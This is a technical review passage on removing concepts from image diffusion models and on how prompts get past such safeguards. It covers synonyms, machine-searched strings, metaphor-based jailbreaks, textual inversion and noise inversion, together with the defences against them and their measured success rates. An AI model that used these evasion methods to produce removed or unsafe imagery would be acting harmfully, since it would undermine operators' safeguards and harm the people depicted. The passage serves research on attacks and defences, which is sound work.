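*SELECT* (2025) describes concept removal in general as redirection, in which the edited model should treat the concept as the original model treated a substitute and treat everything else as before. *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) argues that most methods, including ESD, do this explicitly or implicitly. The choice of substitute then affects how thoroughly the concept is removed and what else the model loses.

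Heng and Soh had already suggested automating the choice of a substitute as future work. Kumari and colleagues thought the choice made little difference, but they tested this on only one concept, Grumpy Cat, which disappeared whether they replaced it with a British Shorthair or with the whole cat family.

In *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025) removed each of 25 concepts separately from Stable Diffusion 1.4. The concepts came from five groups: dogs, vehicles, musical instruments, buildings and equipment. For each removal, they generated 500 images of each of the 25 concepts and checked how many images a classifier still recognised.

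When an empty prompt replaced the removed concept, the damage was mostly to other concepts in its group. Removing the English springer, a breed of spaniel, worsened images of other dogs but didn't affect most vehicles and instruments. Removing concept A could damage B more than removing B damaged A. Two concepts that the model already drew poorly, the oboe and the bell cote (a small shelter for church bells), got worse whichever concept the team removed. The pattern was similar in version 2.1, except that the two vulnerable concepts were the projector and the bell cote.

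The team then removed one concept from each group with seven different substitutes:

- A synonym caused the least damage to other concepts but also removed the least.
- Unrelated concepts did about as much damage as an empty prompt.
- A close relative preserved other concepts best. Examples are another breed of spaniel for the English springer, or a moving van for a garbage truck.

Close relatives also did better than a general category such as "dog", the kind of substitute Kumari and colleagues had used. A likely reason is that the model has to change less to turn one spaniel into another.

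To find good substitutes automatically, the team developed Adaptive Guided Erasure (AGE). At each training step, it looks for the substitute a that makes the following sum as large as possible, then changes the model to make the sum smaller:

‖e_new(z,c) − e_old(z,a)‖² + λ·‖e_new(z,a) − e_old(z,a)‖²

The search avoids synonyms because a synonym and the concept give similar predictions, which makes the first term small. The second term is large for concepts that the editing has already disturbed, usually ones closely related to the concept being removed, and reducing this term repairs them. The search can also blend several words. For nudity, it passed through "model", "drawing" and "toy".

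Bui and colleagues tested AGE by removing five of the ten objects from the ESD experiments at the same time:

| Method | Removed objects not recognised | Other objects recognised | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 22% | 78% | 16.1 |
| ESD | 96% | 41% | 17.9 |
| UCE | 100% | 23% | 19.1 |
| Concept Ablation | 98% | 44% | 16.6 |
| AGE | 98% | 74% | 16.1 |

UCE removed all five objects completely but also lost most of the others. This loss had not appeared in UCE's original tests, which removed one object at a time. AGE kept nearly all of the other objects. On I2P, NudeNet found exposed body parts in 1.5% of AGE's images, compared with 2.4% for ESD, 3.4% for UCE and 9.3% for Concept Ablation.

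Later papers choose the substitute in different ways. *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* uses what CLIP has learned about words and images to find one. *Differential Vector Erasure* (2026), a training-free method for newer models such as Stable Diffusion 3, has a language model choose. The language model is instructed to prefer the broader category and, if no clear one exists, to pick something of the same kind that looks distinctly different. Bui and colleagues recommend almost the opposite. *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (2026) leaves the choice to the user, with examples such as "laptop" for a MacBook and "dressed person" for nudity.

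Farashah and colleagues doubt that the model needs a replacement for the removed concept. Their method, TEA, retrains the text encoder and uses safe prompts only to mark the safe side of a boundary. At first, these prompts named substitutes such as dresses or swimwear. When they simply deleted the unsafe word instead, the method still removed the concept. But deleting a word doesn't always make a prompt safe. For example, a prompt about a woman taking a bath is still associated with nudity.

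### Damage to related concepts

To measure side effects, researchers must decide what belongs to the erased concept. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2025) includes the concept's subtypes and combinations. The model should still be able to draw everything else. For example, a model with cars erased should not draw a small red car, and one with cats erased should not draw kittens but should still draw tigers.

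*Erasing More Than Intended?* (2025) tested three methods on exactly this case. One was Receler, which includes training against adversarial prompts. The figures show how often CLIP recognised the animal or object in the prompt:

| Prompt | Original model | ESD | UCE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat (removed) | 100% | 14% | 47% | 5% |
| Kitten | 100% | 29% | 73% | 2% |
| British Shorthair | 90% | 47% | 64% | 14% |
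| Lynx | 94% | 75% | 69% | 12% |
| Tiger | 100% | 94% | 90% | 27% |
| Panther | 84% | 42% | 68% | 15% |
| House | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

UCE left almost three quarters of the kittens, so it had mostly weakened the word "cat". Receler removed the kittens but also most of the tigers. ESD fell between the two but still halved the number of panthers. None of the methods affected houses.

*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (2025) found that removing a concept can also affect more distant concepts. Removing Van Gogh's style changed pictures of churches and pictures in Picasso's style. The changes were greatest with gradient ascent, which trains the model to make worse predictions for the concept, and with STEREO, an adversarially trained method.

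Shi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, looked at even finer distinctions. They removed single flower species and dog breeds, then tested whether the model could still draw the others. In each cell of the table, the first figure is the accuracy on the removed flower or dog, which should be low, and the second is the accuracy on its relatives, which should be high. Both are 100% for the original model.

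| Removed concept | ESD-x | ESD-u | UCE | Shi and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpine sea holly | 4% / 70% | 16% / 66% | 0% / 62% | 0% / 82% |
| Camellia | 8% / 63% | 8% / 63% | 32% / 58% | 12% / 84% |
| Chesapeake Bay retriever | 24% / 50% | 32% / 42% | 4% / 49% | 16% / 79% |
| Bluetick (a hound) | 12% / 67% | 4% / 48% | 0% / 57% | 0% / 76% |

The older methods lost between 30% and 58% of the accuracy on related flowers or dogs, while Shi and colleagues' own method, NLCE, lost between 16% and 24%. NLCE first compares embeddings to find the concepts most similar to the one being removed. It then weakens the removed concept's direction in the cross-attention layers and adds back part of what the similar concepts share with it. Finally, it blanks the model's internal features wherever the attention maps still show traces of the removed concept.

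NLCE removed less of the retriever than UCE did, so it wasn't better on both measures in every test. It needs no training, but it carries out its last two stages while the model is generating an image, so unlike ESD or UCE, it depends partly on the program that runs the model.

### The claim of permanence

Gandikota and colleagues considered ESD's main advantage to be that the removal does not depend on the surrounding program. They believed that even someone with the weights could not circumvent it, and concluded that developers could safely distribute the edited model.

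Kumari and colleagues, writing in the same month, were more cautious about Concept Ablation. They warned that someone with full access to the weights could train the concept back into the model, and thought that someone without the weights might still find a prompt that produced it, though this would be harder.

ESD's experiments don't show which of these views is right, because they measured how the edited model responds to ordinary prompts, not to a user trying to bring a concept back. *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2023) tested seven removal methods against such a user later that year.

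## What kinds of prompt get past these mechanisms?

The prompts that defeat a safeguard range from ordinary sentences to meaningless strings found by computer search. They work largely because developers fit each safeguard to a few descriptions of the unwanted content, but the image model produces that content in response to many others.

### Five kinds of prompt

Suppose developers have removed the English springer spaniel from Stable Diffusion, and a service running the model also blocks prompts that name the breed. The table shows how a prompt could still produce an image of one.

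| Kind of prompt | Example with the springer | Access needed | What it mainly defeats | How easy it is to notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implied concept | A pheasant shoot, where the model tends to add a springer | Black-box | Word lists, removal tied to a name | Very hard; the user may not intend it |
| Synonym or related idea | A description of the coat and ears | Black-box | Word lists, removal tied to a name | Hard |
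| Concept among unrelated detail | A long description of a village fair that mentions the dog once | Black-box | Filters that summarise the whole prompt | Easy for a careful reader, harder for software |
| Machine-searched string | Word fragments whose embedding resembles the breed's | A copy of the text encoder; some programs also need the model's weights | Word lists, guidance, concept removal | Easy for a person and for many filters |
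| Fluent prompt from a language model | A polished scene that suggests the dog by association | Black-box, plus a language model | Filters trained on examples of unsafe text | Hard |

I2P, which comes from ordinary users, consists largely of prompts of the first kind.

*Latent Guard* (Liu, Khakzar and colleagues, 2024) measured how much synonyms help unsafe prompts get past a word list. The list was tested on equal numbers of safe and unsafe prompts, so guessing would be right half the time. It classified 81% correctly when the unsafe prompts used its own words, but only 55% after a language model replaced those words with synonyms.

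Unrelated detail in a prompt can hide a forbidden concept from a filter. In the same tests, one filter compared the CLIP embedding of the whole prompt with the embedding of each forbidden concept. It was right only 63% of the time even when the prompt named the concept, because the other words also affect the embedding.

Strings found by automated search get past word lists because they contain no listed word, but they can be detected from their embeddings. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested five attacks on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with various filters. MMA-Diffusion, which searches for such strings, often defeated a keyword list but did worst of the five against a classifier that works on text features. Attacks that used a language model to write fluent prompts did much better against that classifier because they expressed the content through metaphor and association.

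A service could try to reject nonsense prompts by their perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. That would also reject many ordinary users' prompts. The real users' prompts in I2P have an average perplexity of 2,587, compared with 86 for the prompts that a language model had polished for *T2I-RiskyPrompt*, probably because people often write image prompts as lists of keywords, which read oddly as English. Newer attacks avoid this kind of detection. *AutoPrompt* (2025), for example, penalises high perplexity during its search, so the resulting prompts are readable.

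The five kinds overlap. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* groups the SneakyPrompt attack with those that invent words, while *SafeGuider* (Qi, Tang and colleagues, 2025) groups it with those that substitute natural-sounding words.

### Many prompts, one picture

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, studied what they call visual synonyms, phrases that mean something different from the forbidden concept but produce pictures that look like it. They require the phrase's embedding to be closer to a harmless comparison than to the forbidden description:

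cos(E(syn), E(ben)) − cos(E(syn), E(exp)) ≥ δ

E turns a prompt into its embedding, syn is the visual synonym, ben is the harmless comparison, exp is the explicit description, and δ is a chosen positive margin.

In an example with invented numbers, a description of a springer's coat has a similarity of 0.85 to a sentence about a terrier and 0.60 to the breed's name. A filter that blocks any prompt whose similarity to the name is above 0.70 would let the description through. Lowering the threshold to 0.55 would block it, but would also block the terrier sentence if that sentence's similarity to the name were 0.58.

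The difference between visual synonyms and explicit descriptions largely disappears as the model generates the image. Huang and colleagues compared the model's internal features for each prompt with those for an explicit description. In the early steps, the features for visual synonyms resembled those for harmless prompts, but in the middle steps they moved towards those for explicit ones.

The team traced this change to particular attention heads, the parallel calculations that make up an attention layer. About 10% of the heads accounted for nearly 70% of the measured link to violent content. Their defence, AEGIS, pushes the output of such heads away from the explicit description whenever the two become similar. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, it reduced the share of visual synonyms that produced nudity from 98% to 3%, which is good evidence that these heads help create the content rather than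 just respond to it.

The older safeguards depend much more on how the unwanted content is described, whether in a word list, the concepts listed for Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD), or the names given to Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD) and Unified Concept Editing (UCE). Each has some effect on prompts that use different wording, but the effect weakens as the prompt gets further from the description. In the same nudity test, visual synonyms succeeded 80% of the time against ESD-u, 55% against SLD Strong and 30% against UCE.

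Developers can make a safeguard cover more descriptions, but harmless neighbours then suffer, as tigers did when Receler removed cats.

### Why prompts work on other models

Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 use the same CLIP text encoder. ESD, UCE and SLD leave it unchanged, so a prompt has the same embedding in the original model and in every protected copy. A string whose embedding resembles the springer's therefore starts with the same advantage in all of them. An attacker can search for such a string using a public copy of the encoder, then use it on someone else's service.

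*PromptSafe* (2025), a defence that trains an embedding to make prompts safer, provides similar evidence. An embedding trained on Stable Diffusion 1.4 remained effective on 1.5 but was less effective on version 2 and SDXL, which use different text encoders.

Prompts can also transfer between models with different text encoders. Version 2.1 has a different encoder from version 1.4 and was trained on filtered data. In Huang and colleagues' tests without added protection, the rate of nudity fell from 73% on version 1.4 to 31% on version 2.1 for MMA-Diffusion prompts, but only from 94% to 82% for Ring-A-Bell prompts. Different encoders learn from similar captions, which may explain why some prompts work on both.

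Fluent prompts depend even less on one encoder, because they only require a model that can interpret the language. *Metaphor-based Jailbreak Attacks on Text-to-Image Models* (2025) reports that prompts found on Stable Diffusion 1.4 still succeeded more than half the time on Stable Diffusion 3 and on FLUX, a model from Black Forest Labs, with the same text and image filters in place. The success rate dropped slightly, which the paper attributes to differences in how well the models interpret implied meaning.

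Prompts also transfer between defences, and one that defeats a strong defence may well defeat weaker ones. *AutoPrompt* generated prompts against AdvUnlearn, which retrains the text encoder to resist attacks, and those prompts succeeded more than 40% of the time on three other protected models.

A newer model can be easier to misuse because it understands prompts better. In *T2I-RiskyPrompt*, 79% of risky prompts produced the intended content on Stable Diffusion 1.4, 82% on SDXL and 92% on Stable Diffusion 3. But the paper included only prompts that had worked when tested on Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, which partly explains the 92%.

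### Different mechanisms on the same prompts

*Iterative Prompt Refinement for Safer Text-to-Image Generation* (Jeon, Oh and colleagues, 2025) compared several safeguards on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The comparison used a set of template prompts, which insert various phrases into fixed sentence patterns, and 50 I2P prompts from each of six categories, leaving out hate.

They scored the images in two ways. One was the Multi-Headed Safety Classifier (MHSC), which is built on CLIP and has a separate output for each kind of unsafe content. The other counted an image as inappropriate if either Q16 or NudeNet flagged it. The figures are percentages of images:

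| Protection | I2P, MHSC | Templates, MHSC | I2P, Q16 or NudeNet | Templates, Q16 or NudeNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 74 | 49 | 72 |
| Negative prompt | 17 | 58 | 27 | 44 |
| ESD-u | 14 | 72 | 24 | 70 |
| SLD Medium | 16 | 56 | 29 | 44 |
| SLD Max | 13 | 36 | 18 | 26 |

ESD-u did slightly better than a negative prompt on I2P but had almost no effect on the templates. The choice of detector changes the numbers, especially on I2P, but not this result. Jeon and colleagues gave both methods the same list of unwanted content from SLD, so the list doesn't explain the difference. It may arise because guidance calculates a new correction for every picture, whereas ESD's correction was fixed during training on images generated from that list. A good score on I2P therefore doesn't show that a safeguard will withstand other prompts.

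Qi and colleagues included text filters in a similar comparison. All the prompts here aim at sexual content, and the last column gives the share of ordinary COCO captions that a filter blocked. All figures are percentages:

| Safeguard | I2P, sexual | SneakyPrompt | Ring-A-Bell | P4D | Harmless captions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation (text) | 91 | 33 | 26 | 70 | 1 |
| NSFW Text Classifier | 25 | 7 | 2 | 15 | 35 |
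| GuardT2I (text) | 25 | 7 | 1 | 11 | 48 |
| Stable Diffusion's image filter | 40 | 36 | 7 | 29 | 1 |
| ESD | 32 | 39 | 85 | 78 | – |
| SLD Max | 49 | 53 | 81 | 91 | – |

The text filters missed more of the ordinary I2P prompts than of the strings that Ring-A-Bell and P4D found by search, while ESD and SLD did much worse on the searched strings. This may be because a successful search produces a prompt with an unusually strong link to the forbidden concept. That link would be too strong for ESD or SLD to suppress, but it would also make the prompt easier for a text filter to detect than an ordinary one.

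The rows aren't fully comparable. For a filter, Qi and colleagues counted every prompt that got through, even if the picture would have been harmless. For ESD and SLD, they generated three images per prompt and checked them for nudity. The two strongest text filters also succeed partly because they block so much, including a third to a half of the harmless captions.

### Latent Guard: looking for concepts in the embedding

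Several newer defences try to detect or rewrite dangerous prompts without blocking so many harmless ones. Latent Guard still uses a list of forbidden concepts but looks for them in the prompt's text embedding. A small network uses attention to pick out the parts of the prompt that relate to each concept, which reduces the influence of unrelated words. Latent Guard then blocks the prompt if the resulting embedding is close enough to that of any concept on the list.

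Liu, Khakzar and colleagues trained this network on pairs of prompts written by a language model. In the springer example, the unsafe prompt might describe a springer asleep on a sofa and the safe one a cat asleep on the same sofa, so the network learns to ignore the sofa. When the safe prompts were left out of training, the network's score for telling safe prompts from unsafe ones that used synonyms fell from 0.91 to 0.61, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

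The figures are percentages of prompts classified correctly:

| Filter | Listed words | Synonyms | Adversarial text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 81 | 55 | 59 |
| Language model | 75 | 76 | 87 |
| Latent Guard | 87 | 83 | 83 |

The adversarial text came from a search for strings with the same embedding as the original unsafe prompt. Latent Guard works on that embedding, so the search preserved the information needed to detect the prompt. Latent Guard also checks a prompt against 578 concepts in about a millisecond, while the language model took 0.38 seconds. An operator can add a concept without retraining.

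Latent Guard did worse on prompts from other sources, correctly classifying only 70% of a mixture of I2P prompts and harmless captions. It still needs someone to anticipate which concepts to forbid, and removing half the concepts from its list lowered accuracy to 63%.

### SafeGuider: classifying, then trimming

SafeGuider detects unsafe prompts without a list of concepts. It uses the vector of the token that marks the end of the prompt, which CLIP's text encoder fills with information from all the other tokens. Qi and colleagues trained a small classifier on these vectors from about 16,000 safe and adversarial prompts. If the classifier labels a prompt unsafe, the program searches for tokens to leave out until the embedding scores as safe but still resembles the original, so the user gets a picture instead of a refusal.

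The classifier missed 5.5% of the sexual prompts in I2P, 2.8% of those from SneakyPrompt and less than 0.5% of those from Ring-A-Bell and P4D. It wrongly flagged 0.15% of COCO captions and 0.7% of captions from another collection. The complete system increased the average time per prompt from 65 to 77 seconds on the team's machine.

The team also attacked SafeGuider with full knowledge of how it works. When they searched only for prompts that the classifier would accept, 7.3% got through. Only 13% of those still produced nudity, so about 1% succeeded overall. Searching for prompts that would both pass the classifier and produce nudity raised the success rate to at most 1.84%. These two aims conflict because removing the signs of nudity from the embedding usually removes the nudity from the picture. This reasoning applies to typed prompts, but not to attacks where the user can feed an altered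 embedding straight into the model.

Huang and colleagues later found much higher failure rates when they checked SafeGuider's finished images for nudity, which appeared for 22% of Ring-A-Bell prompts and 37% of visual synonyms. The Ring-A-Bell result contradicts the original paper less than it seems to, because Qi and colleagues' near-zero figure counts prompts that the classifier failed to flag. Flagged prompts still produce pictures, and by Qi and colleagues' own measurements, trimming those prompts removed only 82% of the nudity. The result for visual synonyms suggests a more basic weakness, which is that a classifier can withstand a search for strings that evade it and still miss natural phrases it never learned to associate with nudity.

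### Rewriting the prompt after looking at the image

A filter that processes only text has to predict what the image model will draw. Iterative prompt refinement (IPR), a method by Jeon and colleagues, instead gives a vision-language model both the user's prompt and the generated image. The model then either keeps the image or rewrites the prompt for another attempt. They trained the model first on decisions by GPT-4.1, then by rewarding images that Q16 classified as safe and that matched the original prompt.

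With up to three rewrites, the unsafe rate measured by MHSC fell from 25% to 11% on I2P and from 74% to 20% on the templates. MHSC is a fairer measure than Q16 because part of the training reward came from Q16. Adding IPR to ESD-u reduced its unsafe rate on the templates from 72% to 14%, so rewriting the prompts prevented most of the unsafe images that the edited model still produced. For deliberate jailbreak prompts, the paper gives examples with DALL-E 3 but no success rate.

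IPR often rewrites prompts too much. The standard version, with three billion parameters, accepted an image within three rounds for only 15% of the I2P prompts. A larger version did so for 89% and stayed closer to the users' requests. Its unsafe rate was slightly higher, at 16% compared with 13%, as measured by Q16 and NudeNet. Each extra round requires generating another image.

Lee, Yoon and Kang (2026), in *SPOT*, tried to restrict changes to the prompts that need them. They start from a mathematical limit:

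unsafe rate after ≥ unsafe rate before − TV

The total variation distance (TV) is the largest difference between the probabilities that the original and protected systems assign to the same set of images. If a prompt produces unsafe images 36% of the time in the original system and the target is 6%, the TV between the two systems on that prompt must be at least 0.30. A prompt that already meets the target requires no change.

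SPOT therefore looks for a safe prompt close to the original. A language model proposes rewrites and estimates how risky each one is, and the program chooses the one with the lowest score:

score = d + α·max(0, u − τ)

- d is the distance in meaning from the original prompt.
- u is the language model's estimate of the risk.
- τ is the highest risk that the operator accepts.
- α sets how heavily the score penalises anything riskier.

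This example uses τ = 0.05 and α = 2, with invented values for two rewrites. One stays close to the original (d = 0.20) but is risky (u = 0.30), so it scores 0.20 + 2 × (0.30 − 0.05) = 0.70. The other changes more (d = 0.50), but its risk of 0.04 is below τ, so it gets no penalty and scores 0.50. The program picks the second rewrite because its score is lower. It then generates an image, and a vision-language model checks the image against the same τ. If the image fails, the program starts again. SPOT was 61% faster than IPR because it compares rewrites before generating any images.

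Lee and colleagues tested the methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with three sets of unsafe prompts. The figures are percentages of images that Q16 or NudeNet flagged:

| Method | CoProV2 | I2P | Unsafe Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 51 | 36 | 52 |
| SLD | 27 | 19 | 30 |
| ESD-u | 22 | 25 | 21 |
| UCE | 33 | 30 | 38 |
| Latent Guard | 6 | 16 | 10 |
| IPR | 8 | 8 | 9 |
| SPOT | 4 | 6 | 4 |

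ESD-u did far better on the Unsafe Diffusion prompts than on Jeon and colleagues' templates, although both sets come from the same 2023 study. Evidently, not all prompts outside I2P defeat it.

Adversarial prompts raised SPOT's unsafe rate on CoProV2 only slightly, from 4% to 5% with Ring-A-Bell and SneakyPrompt and to 6% with MMA-Diffusion and P4D. An odd string may make the language model rank the rewrites badly, but the resulting picture still has to pass the image check. SPOT also left 97.7% of harmless captions unchanged, compared with 54.9% for IPR.

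For 3.6% of prompts, SPOT used up its attempts without producing an image that passed its check. It is designed to return the last image in that case, though a service could withhold it instead. Lee and colleagues note that the checking model can make mistakes, and that rewriting cannot preserve a request whose whole point is the unsafe content. They recommend SPOT as one layer among several, with human review where the stakes are high.

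## Is a removed concept gone, or only hidden?

A prompt that makes a protected model draw a removed concept shows that the model still has the ability to draw it. When a prompt fails, the ability may be gone, or the prompt may not have triggered it. Researchers have therefore also tested protected models with inputs that can't be typed, such as invented word vectors, half-finished pictures and chosen starting noise.

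### The input-filter hypothesis

In *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Minh Pham and colleagues proposed that removal acts much like an input filter. Developers test a protected model with the concept's name and related prompts, and the model does draw something else for those inputs. If they are right, a model with the springer spaniel removed no longer responds properly to the breed's name, but its weights still contain whatever it used to draw the coat and ears.

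If that is right, some other input should still produce a springer. To find one, Pham and colleagues adapted textual inversion, a technique that people use to give a model a new word for something of their own, such as a pet. CLIP's text encoder begins by looking up a fixed vector for each token, which has 768 numbers in version 1. Textual inversion adds an invented word to the list and adjusts its vector until the model predicts the noise in some example pictures as well as possible. It minimises the same kind of quantity as the original training:

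‖ε − e(z,v)‖²

Here v is the vector of the invented word. The search changes only v and leaves the weights as the developers released them. Pham and colleagues imposed this rule because an attacker who could also change the weights would only need to train the model on pictures of the concept.

They tested five removal methods, negative prompts and Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD), all on Stable Diffusion 1.4. A classifier judged pictures of ten objects, and a celebrity detector judged pictures of Brad Pitt and Angelina Jolie. The figures are percentages of images in which the software recognised the removed object or person:

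| Safeguard | Objects, by name | Objects, learned vector | Celebrities, by name | Celebrities, learned vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD) | 0.2 | 60.1 | 0.4 | 60.7 |
| Unified Concept Editing (UCE) | 2.9 | 59.4 | 0.0 | 62.3 |
| Concept Ablation | 0.04 | 45.5 | 1.9 | 76.6 |
| Forget-Me-Not | 3.9 | 44.6 | 0.3 | 47.0 |
| Selective Amnesia | 10.6 | 40.3 | 4.8 | 67.1 |
| Negative prompt | 28.6 | 76.2 | 44.7 | 73.2 |
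| SLD Medium | 23.0 | 79.5 | 5.0 | 72.3 |

Across the seven methods, average accuracy on objects rose from 9.9% to 57.9%, compared with 77.9% for the original model. For celebrities, the paper reports a rise from 8.2% to 67.1%. The 67.1% seems to be a mistake, since it matches the figure for Selective Amnesia alone and the seven results average 65.6%.

The search also brought back artistic styles. In a 50-person version of the ESD paper's rating test, the edited model's images averaged 1.31 out of 5 when the prompt named the artist and 3.7 with a learned vector, which was higher than the original model's imitations scored. A likely reason is that the search used real examples of the style, while the original model was given only the artist's name.

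For nudity, the attack raised NudeNet's average count of exposed body parts from 26 to 171, compared with 100 for the original model. That comparison makes the attack look stronger than it is, because Pham and colleagues put the learned vector for nudity in front of every I2P prompt but gave the original model the prompts unchanged.

The paper's conclusion that an attacker can fully circumvent all seven methods is too strong. The search never recovered churches or springers from the Forget-Me-Not models and recovered chain saws from Selective Amnesia only 2% of the time. According to the paper, the models that resisted the search could also be bad at drawing unrelated things.

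Negative prompts and SLD leave the weights unchanged, so the concept is still there and they don't really belong in a test of whether it is gone. The test does show that a suitable input can get around them. Finding one took more work than for the removal methods, because ordinary textual inversion failed. Pham and colleagues had to include the guidance formula in the search so that the vector would counteract the steering. SLD Max resisted best, but it could transform the whole image.

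### Could the search teach the model something new?

One objection is that the search uses pictures of the removed concept, so the vector may carry the concept into a model that had lost it. A vector of 768 numbers can't hold much information, but it might be enough to specify a church if the model can still generate towers and arched windows.

In the first of two control experiments, Pham and colleagues tried textual inversion on four film characters with the unprotected model. LAION-5B contains many copies of pictures of Sonic and Miles Morales, but few of Gwen Stacy. They found none of Spider-Man 2099, whose film came out after LAION had assembled the collection. Textual inversion worked much worse for the last two characters.

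For the other control, they trained two small models from scratch on handwritten digits and left the zeros out of one training set. Textual inversion produced worse zeros with the model trained without them.

Both results count against the objection, but the evidence is example pictures, without success rates. The film characters also differ in ways other than how often they appear online. The digit experiment is better controlled because only the training data differed, though a model of handwritten digits is very different from Stable Diffusion.

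The vectors that Pham and colleagues learned on protected models also produced the concept in the original model. They take this as a sign that removal had only reassigned the concept to different inputs. I2P-style tests that use the concept's name could not have revealed this.

The controls don't provide a baseline for a successful removal. Friedrich and colleagues found that a model trained on filtered data can still combine safe elements into unsafe images, so even a model that had truly lost a concept might score above zero. The proper comparison would be with a second Stable Diffusion trained without the concept, which would be very expensive.

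### Avoiding a concept or destroying it

Two years later, *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* replaced the single hypothesis with two possible mechanisms. Kevin Lu led the team, which included Pham and Rohit Gandikota, the lead author of the ESD paper.

In the first mechanism, avoidance, the prompt no longer steers the model to the concept, but the model can still draw it if something else leads it there. In the second, destruction, the model is unlikely to draw the concept whatever the input. For example, the prompt may still steer the model towards a springer spaniel, but the model can't draw one, so it draws the nearest thing it can.

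Lu and colleagues tested several methods on ten objects and three artistic styles, including two that the earlier study had not covered. One was gradient ascent, which trains the model to make worse predictions for the concept. The other was STEREO, whose training includes attacks. They used four kinds of test besides ordinary prompts:

- Searched inputs: textual inversion, and adversarial prompts from UnlearnDiffAtk.
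- Inpainting: the model fills in a blank square in the middle of a picture of the concept.
- Half-made images: the original model carries out the first 5 or 10 of 50 steps, and the protected model finishes the picture.
- Added noise: the program adds extra random noise after each step, so that the image can wander away from the path that the edited model would normally take.

The figures show how often a classifier recognised the removed concept, except in the last row:

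| Test | UCE | ESD-x | ESD-u | Gradient ascent | STEREO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 4.4% | 3.6% | 1.0% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| Learned vector | 71.2% | 65.9% | 31.8% | 0.6% | 6.3% |
| UnlearnDiffAtk | 26.8% | 21.0% | 16.6% | 6.5% | 3.7% |
| Inpainting | 69.1% | 69.1% | 68.5% | 61.7% | 63.8% |
| Half-made image, 5 steps | 42.7% | 37.8% | 32.5% | 1.1% | 3.2% |
| Half-made image, 10 steps | 62.1% | 54.8% | 36.9% | 3.2% | 21.2% |
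| Added noise | 21.9% | 30.7% | 27.7% | 2.7% | 1.1% |
| Unrelated concepts recognised | 75.0% | 71.3% | 70.4% | 52.2% | 52.8% |

With ordinary prompts, all five methods look almost equally good. The learned vectors reveal the differences between them. UCE and ESD seem to make the model avoid the concept, while gradient ascent seems to destroy it. But as the last row shows, models edited with the two most resistant methods could draw only about half of the unrelated concepts recognisably, compared with 70% to 75% for the others.

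The inpainting row provides very little information, because the blank square covered only about a fifth of the picture and the classifier processed the whole picture. It could therefore recognise a church from the part that the model hadn't changed. CLIP scores for the square alone, which are more informative, were 29.5 for the original model, 26.9 for UCE and 22.7 for STEREO.

Tests that start from half-made images have a similar problem, because the original model has already made part of the image. By step 10 the composition is largely settled, and the protected model may only need to add plausible detail. Still, every method was given the same start, and UCE completed the concept almost three times as often as STEREO.

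STEREO falls between the two categories. It almost never produced the concept when given 5 steps of help, but did so about a fifth of the time when given 10. A method based on task vectors, which trains the model on the concept and then moves the weights in the opposite direction, also had mixed results. It resisted learned vectors about as well as STEREO (6.2%) but still filled in recognisable parts of *The Starry Night*. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the division isn't absolute.

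In the test with added noise, the program generated many versions of each picture and kept the one closest to the concept, so the score isn't the chance of success for a single image. Much of the effect also came from the ordinary random noise that standard image generators can add at each step. With one such setting, the rates were already 18% for UCE, 21% for ESD-x and 14% for ESD-u. But in some cases the test recovered a church from gradient ascent or STEREO with the same prompt and seed on which both searches had failed.

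As a further test of their two categories, Lu and colleagues gradually strengthened the removal and looked at what the models generated in place of the concept. Gradient ascent tended to settle on one consistent replacement, as if the prompt still steered the model toward something specific. ESD produced varied pictures, more like those made without a prompt. These results are what we would expect from the two mechanisms, although a model that merely avoids a concept could also happen to produce the same replacement every time.

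### Starting from the right noise

All the searches for words and vectors go through the prompt, but every image also depends on its starting noise. Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues asked in *Memories of Forgotten Concepts* (2025) whether a protected model could still generate a removed concept if given the right starting noise.

Researchers used inversion, which runs the generation process backwards from a finished picture to find the starting noise that would lead the model to it. They inverted pictures of six removed concepts with models altered by nine removal methods, then ran each model forwards from the noise they had found. The models generally rebuilt the pictures closely, averaging at least 25 decibels on a standard measure of how well two images match.

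A perfect copy would mean little if it required freakish starting noise, so Rusanovsky and colleagues also measured how likely the noise was. Stable Diffusion draws its starting noise from a normal distribution, for which

−log p(z) = ½‖z‖² + constant

The likelihood therefore depends only on the vector's length. With 16,384 numbers, the typical length is about 128. They compared the noise for removed concepts with the noise for ordinary photographs:

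d = D(removed, random) / D(ordinary, random)

The score d measures how far apart two distributions of log-likelihoods are. If the values for ordinary photographs were 100 units from those for random noise and the values for removed churches were 150 units away, d would be 1.5. A successful removal should give a high d, because it should make pictures of the concept unlikely while leaving the likelihood of other pictures unchanged. The paper's illustration of a good result has a d of 43, but the highest measured value was 2.49, for parachutes removed with ESD. Many protected models scored about the same as the unprotected one.

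They then showed that a picture has many such starting points. For each of five pictures per concept, they found at least ten that were far apart but led to nearly the same picture. Blocking one of them wouldn't fix the problem, and the paper suggests that complete removal may be intractable.

"Likely" here means only that the noise has a typical length. A user would practically never draw that particular vector at random, because there are vastly more vectors of about that length than anyone could ever try.

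The more serious doubt is that inversion could simply store the picture in the starting noise. The noise has 16,384 numbers, exactly as many as the compressed picture, while a learned word has only 768. Rusanovsky and colleagues tested this by cutting a picture of a church into small patches, shuffling them and inverting the result. The model rebuilt the scrambled picture badly (15 decibels), and the noise was less likely than for the intact church. This suggests that inversion can't reproduce just any picture, but the test used only one.

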